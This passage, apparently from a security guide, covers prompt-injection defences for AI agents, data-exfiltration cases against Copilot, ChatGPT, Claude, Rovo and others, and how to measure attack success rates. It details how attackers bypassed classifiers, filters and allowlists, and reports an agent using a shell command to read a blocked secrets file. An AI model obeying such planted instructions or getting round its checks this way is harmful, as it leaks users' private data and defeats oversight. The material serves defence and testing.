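Read literally, this rule would not stop the attack on the purchasing assistant. The assistant can compare suppliers and also visit a web address, so the rule would let it follow the planted request unless the company or the buyer had already forbidden it. Wallace and colleagues avoided this gap in their browsing data by treating every instruction on a web page as something to ignore. That is safer, but it also means ignoring the harmless line about the basketball score.

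For the training data, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks, each with a high-ranked rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether a response follows it. They chose easy rules so that a failure would reflect confusion about priority rather than the difficulty of the task. An attacking model without safety training then writes the lower-ranked message, tries it on the current version of the target and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. The target earns a reward when its response passes the program's check. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing those counts as a failure.

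After the team trained GPT-5-Mini this way, its average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections against agents, it rose from 44% to 100%, although the training tasks were mostly about passwords, formats and forbidden words. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, it rose only from 88% to 91%.

The 100% was measured on a fixed set of attacks, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks they tried against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts per task against the trained one (an average of 52, compared with 33). This is a large improvement against people who adapt, but the tasks were the same kinds the model had trained on, and none involved stealing data from an agent. When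 the team trained a new model to attack the finished one, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

The training modestly reduced the quality of the model's chat answers. Graders preferred them to answers from o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%. Training without the harmless lookalikes would have made the model slightly more robust, but would have lowered its average helpfulness in safety-related conversations from 77% to 61%.

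Other teams have changed the training method. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how the system and user instructions relate before they answer. Guo and colleagues object that this method uses fixed attack texts and is more likely to make a model refuse too much. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks of instructions and treats violations near the top as more serious.

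### Training models to prefer the user's answer

SecAlign replaces the ranks with one distinction, training models to separate a trusted instruction from the data that comes with it. An earlier method, StruQ, trained models to give the right answer to prompts containing planted instructions. Chen and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a model has so many possible answers that making one good answer more likely does little to make a particular bad answer less likely.

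One solution is to train the model on pairs of answers. Researchers take an ordinary example, such as a request to write a function that checks for prime numbers, and add an unrelated question from another example to its data. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is the reply to the unrelated question. Both answers are already in the original dataset, so nobody has to label anything.

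The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]}\right).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer to the prompt with the planted instruction, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. For either answer, $r$ is how much training has raised its log-probability above its value under a frozen copy of the original model. The constant $\beta$, which the team set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to these changes. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer by 10 and does not change that of the preferred one, the bracket becomes 10 and the loss falls to about 0.31.

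The team then attacked the models with strings that a computer had optimised to make the planted instruction succeed:

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

*Success rate of the strongest optimised attack.*

Hand-written attacks stopped working entirely, and neither model lost quality on general requests. But each test had only one instruction and one piece of data, which is much simpler than an agent's prompt. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied the method to larger models and agent tasks, it seriously harmed their performance. SecAlign's training examples had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, the last instruction can be the user's own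 request, and one such model returned nothing when asked to adjust a rent payment.

*Meta-SecAlign* put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data and had the original model write both the preferred and the rejected answers. On the AgentDojo tasks without attacks, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model completed 84.5% after training with varied positions, compared with 15.5% when the planted text always came last. When the stronger GPT-5 wrote the answers, attacks in InjecAgent, a fixed set of tests, succeeded 28.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% when the original model wrote them. *Meta-SecAlign* attributes the weaker defence to training that focused on imitating another model's style.

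With both changes, attack success rates fell from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent and from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo. Scores on eight tests of ordinary ability fell by at most 2.7 percentage points. The recipe has since improved the balance between security and usefulness in newer models, including Qwen3.6-27B.

The low figures depend on the attacker. The optimised attacks in the original SecAlign tests mostly looked for strings that made the attacker's desired answer more probable. Pandya and colleagues instead looked for strings that shift the model's attention onto the planted instruction. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. With about 25 extra tokens, their attack succeeded 75% of the time against the SecAlign version of Mistral and 57% against the Llama-3 version. It requires the model's weights and the complete prompt, which an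 outsider attacking a company's agent would rarely have. If the company runs a public open-weight model, however, anyone can get the weights.

Attackers without the weights can also succeed. A 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model from Meta was one of the 13 models in the Gray Swan competition, and Dziemian and colleagues collected 217 different successful attacks on it for their benchmark. The participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so they had an easier job than most real attackers. Even so, a near-zero attack success rate on fixed tests didn't mean the model could resist people who kept trying.

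Training still appears to matter more than general ability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2. In the benchmark, 16% of the attacks worked on Google's later Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark included 344 attacks first found on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which exaggerates the difference but can't account for all of it.

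### Marking data before the model reads it

All of these methods leave the embeddings as they are, so the model still has to infer from context which tokens are data. ASIDE, a method from Zverev and colleagues, changes the embedding of each data token and leaves instruction tokens alone. It splits the data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The word "send" then has a different embedding in a supplier's page than in the buyer's request, whatever style the page imitates. The surrounding software controls which tokens are rotated, and an outsider can't change that by writing different text.

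The test of this effect places an unrelated instruction once among the trusted instructions and once in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction when it is among the trusted instructions but not when it is in the data. After ordinary training on the altered embeddings, without any examples of attacks, models scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than models that had only special markers and a prompt explaining them. Usefulness stayed about the same for most models.

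With the rotation, the average success rate of injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one public set of text tasks, but only from 45% to 36% on a harder set. The tests used single exchanges with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, not agents that read dozens of pages. Unlike a role marker, the rotation gives the model a reliable signal of which text is data, but the model still has to learn what to do with that signal. Rotation therefore doesn't rule out prompt injection the way parameterised queries rule out SQL injection.

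## How data reaches the attacker

Even a well-trained model follows some planted instructions, so a defender also has to plan for an agent that does what the attacker asks. The attack still fails if the data doesn't reach the attacker.

### The four stages of a leak

A leak has four stages, and a defender can prevent it by stopping any one of them. The table shows these stages in the attack on the purchasing assistant.

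| Stage | In the purchasing assistant | What the logs can show | Where to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads planted text | It fetches the false supplier directory | The page's address and, if the company stores tool results, its text | Before the text enters the prompt, by screening it or leaving outside material out |
| It obtains private data | It searches the internal documents for the budget | The search phrase and the files it returned, under the buyer's name | At the document store, by limiting what the account can open |
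| It places the data in an outgoing request | It writes the figure into a web address | The complete tool call, including the figure | In the software around the model, which can refuse the call or ask the buyer first |
| The request arrives | The attacker's server records the address | The name of the destination, but usually not the full address, which encryption hides | At the edge of the network, by blocking unknown destinations |

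The first stage can come long before the others. EchoLeak is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, that the security firm Aim Security discovered in January 2025. It began with an email that could sit in the mailbox until a user's question made Copilot retrieve it. Willison describes how the researchers filled the email with sections on likely topics, such as staff onboarding and leave, so that more questions would bring it up. The delay can be even longer when an attack corrupts what the assistant remembers between conversations. CoSnitch, a later Copilot attack covered in TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, relied partly on this method. In both cases, an investigator who checks only the minutes before a leak could miss the source.

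The second stage tends to look like normal work. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, an agent that works across Atlassian's tools for tracking tasks and sharing documents. The user had asked Rovo to organise some tickets, so anyone reading the log would expect it to search through them.

Some products ask for permission before they read private data, which helps only if the software checks that the user gave it. Constantin reports that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, would run any of nine built-in tasks after a click without checking that a person had clicked. Another extension in the same browser could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This attack requires a rogue extension instead of planted text, but both would look much the same in a log, as an approved task reading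 the user's own mail.

The third stage leaves the best evidence, because the agent's own records contain the whole request before it is encrypted. A company should keep every tool call in full, along with the raw text of each answer, since the interface hides an image's address once it displays the picture. Searching those records for a known password or budget figure isn't enough, because the model can encode the data first, for example in base64, a standard encoding that turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols. In a May 2025 attack on GitLab Duo, the assistant of a company that hosts code, the planted instructions were to rewrite private source code in base64, so a search for the original code would have found nothing.

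How much of the fourth stage a company can see depends on whose computer sends the request. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads websites and a user's email to write reports. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so they never passed through the user's browser or the company's network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns that the records of company computers might not show the theft at all. A company that uses a hosted agent therefore needs access to the provider's logs, and should find out whether it can get them before signing a contract.

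Users are unlikely to notice any of this. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction telling Copilot not to mention it, and a victim would have seen at most a broken image. A Rovo user who reopened the chat later saw only the suggested ticket updates. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), an article on a Brazilian forensics site about a newer Copilot attack, lists what an investigator would compare: outside emails from the period, answers that contain image addresses, the browser's requests to outside sites, and the assistant's searches of mailboxes and files. None of these would look suspicious alone, so the investigator can trace the data only by matching an incoming message with a user's ordinary request and an outgoing request.

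### Images that load automatically

Chat interfaces usually let a model write in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that can also embed an image from a web address. To display the image, the user's browser requests that address, and the request carries whatever the model wrote into the address. The user doesn't have to click anything, and the model doesn't need a tool.

Microsoft had built three defences that stood in the way of such a leak from Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how Aim's researchers got past all of them:

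1. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
2. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers. Markdown has more than one way of writing them, and the filter recognised only the most common.
3. A content security policy, which is a list of the sites from which a page may load images, stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser contacted the Teams service, which contacted the attacker.

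The classifier's failure is the hardest of the three to fix, because an attacker can always look for another wording. The other two were ordinary programming mistakes with definite fixes. Microsoft had a complete fix running on its own servers by May 2025, a few weeks before the attack became public. Microsoft's EchoLeak entry in GCVE, a public catalogue of security flaws, tags Copilot as an exclusively hosted service. Customers therefore had nothing to install, but they also had no version number to confirm that they were safe.

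The surest control is an interface that never loads outside images in an answer. A product that needs images can load them from a short list of places where no outsider can receive data, but someone has to maintain that list. In September 2025, researchers at Noma Security disclosed that Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, had kept allowing images from a domain after its registration lapsed. The researchers had registered the domain and received customer data on their own server. Salesforce corrected the list and added a control called Trusted URLs, meant to keep its agents from producing links to untrusted sites.

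The control also has to work in every version of the product and before anything appears on screen. Anthropic fixed an image leak in Claude's iPhone app in December 2024. GitLab Duo displayed its answers as the model wrote them, which, because of a bug, let some content past a filter. The Next Web reports that SearchLeak, a June 2026 attack on Copilot, exploited a related weakness, a race condition in an HTML sanitiser. A sanitiser strips dangerous code out of a page, and in a race condition the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

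*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three new attacks that got data out of Copilot through emails the victim never had to open. One reused EchoLeak's relay trick, putting the data in an image address but using Bing, Microsoft's search engine, as the relay. The earlier fix hadn't removed every Microsoft service that would pass on a request.

### Links and name lookups

A link can carry data as an image can, but normally the user has to click it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot attack that a researcher discovered in February 2024. A phishing email led Copilot to search the inbox and put what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The link looked ordinary, and clicking it sent the data. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. This completely prevents leaks through links but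 makes the assistant less useful for research.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to take data from a production system. The 2024 attack and the earlier cases on Willison's list seem to contradict that claim. EchoLeak mainly shows how little a victim has to do, and is weaker evidence of a new kind of attack.

Some links leak data before anyone clicks them. To contact a website, a browser first looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. That request eventually reaches a server chosen by the name's owner. If the model writes private data into the name itself, the owner can read it in the request, even if a later check stops the page or image from loading.

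*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed, an attack that used DNS. Researchers at Zenity Labs put instructions into a public form that businesses use to collect enquiries. The form feeds directly into the company's customer records, so the attacker needed no login. When a Salesforce agent later processed the enquiry, it looked up other customers and leaked company names and deal sizes. The attack bypassed Trusted URLs, the control Salesforce introduced after the lapsed-domain attack a year earlier.

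Software can close this channel by deleting untrusted addresses from an answer before the browser receives it. A rule that only limits what the browser may load takes effect too late. Agents that run on a company's own servers also need limits on DNS lookups, because a firewall that blocks web traffic may still allow those lookups.

### Web fetches, searches and forms

ShadowLeak sent data out the same way as the attack on the purchasing assistant. Tiny or white-on-white text in an email instructed Deep Research to find sensitive information in the inbox and then visit a web address containing it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, Radware's researchers reported success in every repeated test. Those tests used a finished attack under controlled conditions, so they don't show much about how many drafts an attacker would need to produce one that works.

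The most effective control is to stop the agent from visiting addresses that the model has composed. Anthropic's web fetch tool for Claude opens an address only if its exact text came from the user or another permitted source, such as a web search. If Claude follows a planted instruction to add a password to an address, the software blocks the request because the new address did not come from a permitted source.

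Rovo had no such check, according to PromptArmor. It also had a misleading setting that let administrators switch off web search for the whole organisation but did not remove the tool for opening web addresses, and the attack still worked. An assessor should test a setting like that by asking the agent to open a harmless page on a server whose logs the assessor can read.

Even Anthropic's rule had a gap, which Willison described in July 2026. Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site that asked for the user's name under a false pretext and had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude spelled out the name by following the links in order. Paul had written every address in advance, so none of them contained private data, but the order in which Claude visited them revealed the name.

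Each time the agent chooses among $n$ links, it gives the attacker $\log_2 n$ bits, so a choice among 26 links gives about 4.7 bits, or one letter. A 12-letter name takes 12 fetches, and a six-digit security code takes six fetches from pages with ten links each. Stealing a long contract would take thousands. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem itself, and it stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. An attacker with several pages in the search results could in principle still learn something from which one Claude opens, but far less.

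Paul's site showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. An employee who opened the page in a browser to investigate would have found nothing wrong, which is another reason to store the text the agent received.

Developers can also weaken the rule by accident. Willison pointed out in September 2025 that many applications paste outside text into the message they label as the user's. If an application does this with an email, Anthropic's developer tool treats any web addresses in the email as supplied by the user.

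The search company can read an agent's search query, but an outside attacker normally can't. The danger is greater if the agent can use the search box on any website, because the website's owner receives the query. The purchasing assistant should therefore send queries only to a fixed search provider, and its developer should treat a search on a supplier's site as a web fetch.

Typing into a web page can send data too. In February 2025, the researcher Johann Rehberger tested Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, which usually asked the user to confirm before it submitted a form. He built a page that sent text to its server as the agent typed, without the agent having to submit a form. Operator copied a private email address from a website where the user was logged in and typed it into the page. To prevent this kind of leak, an agent has to ask for confirmation before it types private data into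 an untrusted page.

### Email and messages

An email can carry far more data than a web address can, including whole attachments. The simplest control is to show the user the recipient and the full message before the agent sends it. A company can also let the agent email only people inside the organisation or people the user named in the request.

Exceptions to these rules need care, even when they only let an agent send users information they can already access. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain outside images, and when the user opened a message, the images sent requests to an attacker's server. Those requests could include a download link from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service. Such links can work without a login, so the attacker could download an entire file even though only the link had left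 the company.

A control on recipients would not have caught this. The software also has to strip outside images from messages that an agent writes, and the agent shouldn't be able to create links that open files without a login. Many chat programs pose a similar risk because they automatically fetch linked pages to show previews. If an agent posts a link in a private channel, the chat program can send a request to an outside server before anyone reads the message.

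### Places that outsiders can read

If an agent can publish data where the attacker can read it, the attacker doesn't need a server to receive it. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner tested GitHub's official connector by filing a bug report in a public project. The report asked for more information about the project's author, including their other work. When a user told an agent to look at the bug reports, the agent read the author's private projects and proposed a public change that revealed the projects' names.

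All the traffic in this attack went to GitHub, where the agent had legitimate work, so a list of approved sites would not stop it. The developer can instead give the agent a login that can access only the project it is working on. If a task requires access to both public and private projects, a person should read each public post in full before approving it.

Attackers can use support desks in the same way. Researchers at Cato Networks showed in June 2025 that an outsider could put instructions in a support ticket, wait for an employee to have an agent handle it through Atlassian's connector, and read internal data in the agent's reply. Willison recommended that a person confirm any reply an outsider could see, and doubted that Atlassian could fully fix a connector that met all three conditions for theft.

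An assessor's list of exit channels should include less obvious ways to share data, such as a page on an internal website that contractors can read or a tool that changes who may open a file. Neither requires data to leave the company's systems, so the record of changes to documents and permissions may be the only evidence of a leak.

### Code that can use the network

An agent that runs code can reach the internet without its fetch tool. Any program it writes or starts can open a connection, and the fetch tool's rules don't apply to that connection. The sandbox, the isolated environment where the code runs, has to control these connections.

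OpenAI gave the cloud version of Codex internet access in June 2025 and left it off by default. Users who turn it on can limit it to particular sites and to types of request that normally retrieve data instead of uploading it. Limiting the type of request prevents the agent from sending a file in the request body, but data can still leak through the address, which every request has.

An agent can also use code to get around restrictions on what it reads. By default, Google's coding product Antigravity blocked its agent from opening files that a developer had excluded from the project's shared history. These files often contain passwords and access keys. During a demonstration in November 2025, Antigravity's model was blocked twice, then tried to print the file with an ordinary system command. The restriction applied to the file-reading tools, but the command ran with the developer's own permissions.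 A company should therefore keep valuable keys off any computer where a coding agent runs, or tie them to test accounts with strict spending limits, as Willison suggests.

Documentation is poor evidence that a sandbox blocks outgoing traffic. The sandbox where Copilot can run code was documented as doing so, but one of the three ReLeak attacks got data out through it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) highlights this failure in its advice to developers. A tester can check a sandbox by trying web requests, name lookups and connections to other internal services from inside it.

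### Approved services that an attacker can also use

Many products let an agent contact only approved sites. This greatly reduces the number of places data can go, but it doesn't control who can read the data there.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office files, could by default contact only approved domains. One was Anthropic's developer API, where any customer can store files. In January 2026, researchers planted an instruction containing an access key to their own account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. The network log would have shown ordinary traffic to Anthropic. Blocking the domain could break other functions, so a better control is a gateway that accepts only access keys belonging to the company using the agent.

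The email program Superhuman had a similar flaw the same month. It allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. A form can record an answer contained in a web address, so loading an "image" from such an address could send data to the attacker's form. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, Superhuman's AI assistant submitted the contents of dozens of emails to the form, some of them financial, legal or medical. Superhuman issued a fix.

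Antigravity's default list was worse, because it included a service that lets people create an address and inspect the requests sent to it. The planted text was in letters one pixel high on a web page presented as a technical guide. Codex's optional list of common sources contained 71 domains when OpenAI introduced it, and Willison warned that any of them might provide a way to pass data to an outsider.

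Before approving a site, the company should check whether a stranger with a free account could read anything the agent sends there, and whether the site forwards requests, as the Teams service did. Approving one exact address for one purpose is much safer than approving a whole domain.

### What the vendors fixed

Researchers staged all of these attacks, and none is a known theft from a real victim. The table lists the conditions each attack required and the vendor's response.

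| Case and publication date | Needed beforehand | What the user did | Data exposed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | Copilot could retrieve outside email along with internal data | Asked Copilot a question | Emails and files within Copilot's reach | Fixed in May 2025 |
| SalesBleed, Salesforce Agentforce, September 2026 | A public form that fed customer records | Used the agent normally | Company names and deal sizes; other customer records were within reach | Fixed on August 18, 2026 |
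| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research, September 2025 | A connection to Gmail, and web browsing | Asked for research that used the inbox | Contents of the inbox | Fixed in early August 2025 |
| Atlassian Rovo, 2026 | Planted text in a file, ticket or other source | Uploaded the file and asked for help with tickets | Tickets, documents and data from connected services | No fix more than two months after the report of May 23 |
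| Claude web fetch, July 2026 | Memories of past chats, and web access | Used Claude with the attacker's site | Name, home city and employer | Stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages |
| Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Permission to email the user without approval | Opened the agent's message | Files, through download links | Not stated in Willison's account |
| GitHub connector, May 2025 | Access to public and private projects | Asked the agent to look at bug reports | Names of private projects | Not stated in Willison's account |
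| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, December 2026 | Copilot could retrieve outside email | Made an ordinary request | Confidential internal email | Fixed between September 17 and November 15, 2026 |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | A shared service on the approved list | Gave the agent access to files | Any file the agent could see | Not stated in Willison's account |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | A request-logging service on the approved list | Had the agent use a web guide | Cloud access keys and source code | Listed as a known issue; Google was working on fixes |

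OpenAI received the ShadowLeak report on June 18 and took about seven weeks to fix the flaw, according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. Attackers who found the same flaws independently would have had at least that long to use them.

Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak against customers, and ReLeak's researchers know of no real attacks either. This is reassuring only to the extent that someone could have detected an attack. Detecting a ShadowLeak attack would have fallen mostly to OpenAI, because the requests left from its servers. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are already developing tools for this kind of attack.

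Official severity scores are a poor way to compare these flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's catalogue, lists Microsoft's score for EchoLeak as 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft gave SearchLeak 6.5, while the US database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) attributes the whole difference for SearchLeak to whether the attack needed the user to act. Microsoft lowered its score because the victim had to click a link, but the US database treated the attack as needing no action by the user. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so a careful employee might well have clicked it, and The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) considers it unlikely that ordinary filters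 would have caught it.

A vendor's fix usually closes one route, and another may remain open. Copilot received fixes for clickable links in 2024 and for EchoLeak in 2025, but researchers got data out through SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak in 2026. A company that repeats only the published attack after a fix learns only whether that attack still works. It can learn more by placing a harmless marker, such as an invented project code, among the agent's private data and checking whether any channel will carry the marker to a server it controls.

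## Designing a test and reading its success rate

A marker can show that an exit channel is open, but to find out how often an outsider could get the agent to use it, a tester has to stage complete attacks and count how many succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. It depends heavily on how the tester counts. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, attacks in the same set of runs succeeded in 0.54% of attempts but 7% of scenarios.

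### Running the test

The test should use the agent's real model, system prompt and tools, but in an environment with no access to real data or the public internet. For the purchasing assistant, the tester would copy some supplier websites, fill a document store with invented files and set up a server to stand in for the attacker's. The work then has six steps.

1. Choose the scenarios. Each one pairs an ordinary request, such as comparing gear suppliers, with something an attacker might want, such as a project's budget. The three lists from the exposure assessment show which sources, data and exit channels to combine.
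2. Plant dummy secrets. Every run gets its own invented project code, so that a code in the server's log identifies the run that leaked it.
3. Fix the attacker. The tester takes the attacker described in the exposure assessment and sets an exact number of attempts.
4. Run every task without planted text. These runs give the baseline for leaks and show how many tasks the agent can complete.
5. Run the attacks several times each. The tester restores the environment after every run, so that nothing the agent saved affects the next one.
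6. Record which of the four stages of a leak each attack reached. The server's log shows whether the secret arrived, as long as the tester also searches for encoded versions of it.

A company can start with existing tests. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* is a packaged version of the AgentDojo tests, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has released an extended version. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how staff spent several days fixing bugs and adding attacker goals, such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. Packaged tests are useful for comparing models, but a company still has to test its own agent because its tools and instructions differ from those in the package.

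A test scenario is useful only if the agent reads the planted text. In one task from WASP, a set of attacks on web agents, the agent has to comment on a bug report to say that work is under way. The report contains the attack, but the agent can post the comment without reading the report. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaced this task with one in which the correct comment depends on whether the report mentions critical data loss. For its browser tests, Anthropic chose only environments in which the agent always views the attack.

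The tester should keep the full record of every run. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that they often couldn't correct a misleading comparison afterwards without very detailed logs. They had to run new experiments for their case study.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed attack set is a list of attacks written beforehand and run unchanged against every model. It is easy to run and repeat, so it is useful for checking whether an update has made an agent more vulnerable. An adaptive attacker sees the result of each attempt and revises the attack. A criminal who runs a website could do this by checking its server log after each attempt.

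Attacks developed for a particular agent can succeed far more often than existing ones. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute attacked an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest one the teams developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one random group of tasks and measured them on another, so the 81% doesn't just reflect attacks fitted to particular tasks. *MUZZLE* (2026) measured success rates of 86.7% for an automated attacker and 20% for WASP's fixed templates on the same goals.

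A defence that stops every fixed attack in a test can still fail against attacks designed for it. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) had a second model rewrite each tool result to remove suspicious instructions, and none of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo's messaging tasks, they then added more deceptive templates and an attacking model that had information about the defence and revised its text over ten rounds. Together, these attacks succeeded 30% of the time.

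The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill and budget, and an automated attacker can keep reusing one technique. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which one attack program found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. Researchers then retrained one copy of a small model on each collection. Unfamiliar attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers think the programs mostly reworded a few attacks. With only 40 tasks, chance could explain part of the difference, although the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups. A tester should count distinct techniques as well as successful attacks.

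The success rate also depends on whether the attacker has practised on the test scenarios. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacking program trained on 40 scenarios using older models, then attacked newer models in the same 40. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know the exact deployment. The resulting rate is a cautious estimate of the risk, and fresh scenarios give a better idea of what an attacker unfamiliar with the deployment could do. A sensible plan for the purchasing assistant would be to run a fixed set of tests after every update, and to test it against an adaptive attacker before it first gets access to private data.

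### What each rate measures

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| ASR per attempt | Successful attempts divided by all attempts |
| ASR per scenario | Share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded |
| ASR within *k* attempts | Chance of at least one success in *k* attempts at a scenario, averaged over scenarios |
| Task success without attack | Share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no planted text |
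| Task success under attack | Share of user tasks the agent completes when there is planted text |

The figures for Opus 5 at the start of this section come from a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all. About 15 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in the same scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. A company whose agent does work similar to that scenario should plan for the 7.5% rate, because the 0.54% average includes 13 scenarios in which no attempt succeeded.

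An average success rate can also hide differences in harm. CAISI measured an average of 57% across five attacker goals. These ranged from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends examining the results for each goal separately, since an attack that rarely works can still be the most serious risk.

Task success under attack also needs a definition. *AgentDojo* (2024) counts a task as successful only if the agent completes it without harmful side effects. *SecOPD* (2026) counts the user's task and the attacker's task separately, so both can succeed in the same run, as they did with the purchasing assistant.

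### How the rate grows with more attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. When attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that all $k$ of them fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Anthropic published success rates for one attempt and for 15 attempts on a set of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. These rates can be used to check the assumption that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. For Opus 5, the one-attempt rate was 0.2%, so the formula gives $1-0.998^{15}$, or about 3.0%, for 15 attempts. The measured rate was 2.0%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the one-attempt rate was 3.1%. The formula gives about 38% for 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

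These gaps probably exist because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Rounding doesn't explain them, since the formula would give 2.2% even if the rate for Opus 5 were really 0.15%.

Suppose a test has two scenarios. Each attempt has a 10% chance of success in the first, and the attack never works in the second. The average success rate is 5% per attempt, so the formula gives a 54% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The actual chance is 79% in the first scenario and zero in the second, which averages to 40%. The formula's figure is too high because attempts at the second scenario can't succeed, and some attempts at the first only repeat an earlier success.

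More extreme differences between scenarios produce a gap like Sol's. If each attempt had a 14% chance in 22% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the average success rate would be 3.1% for one attempt and 19.7% within 15. An attacker who picked one of the vulnerable scenarios would then succeed within 15 attempts 90% of the time, compared with the average of about 20%. Many other patterns would fit Sol's results equally well.

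The gap between the formula's estimate and the measured rate can grow with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100 on another Gray Swan benchmark. The formula gives 38% for ten and 99% for 100. CAISI's average of 57% rose to 80% after 25 attempts at each goal, while the formula gives almost 100%.

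When attempts are independent within each scenario but success rates differ between scenarios, the true average is always lower than the formula's result. An adaptive attacker can raise the average, because learning from a failure may make the next attempt more likely to succeed. A tester who needs the rate for 15 attempts should therefore make 15 attempts.

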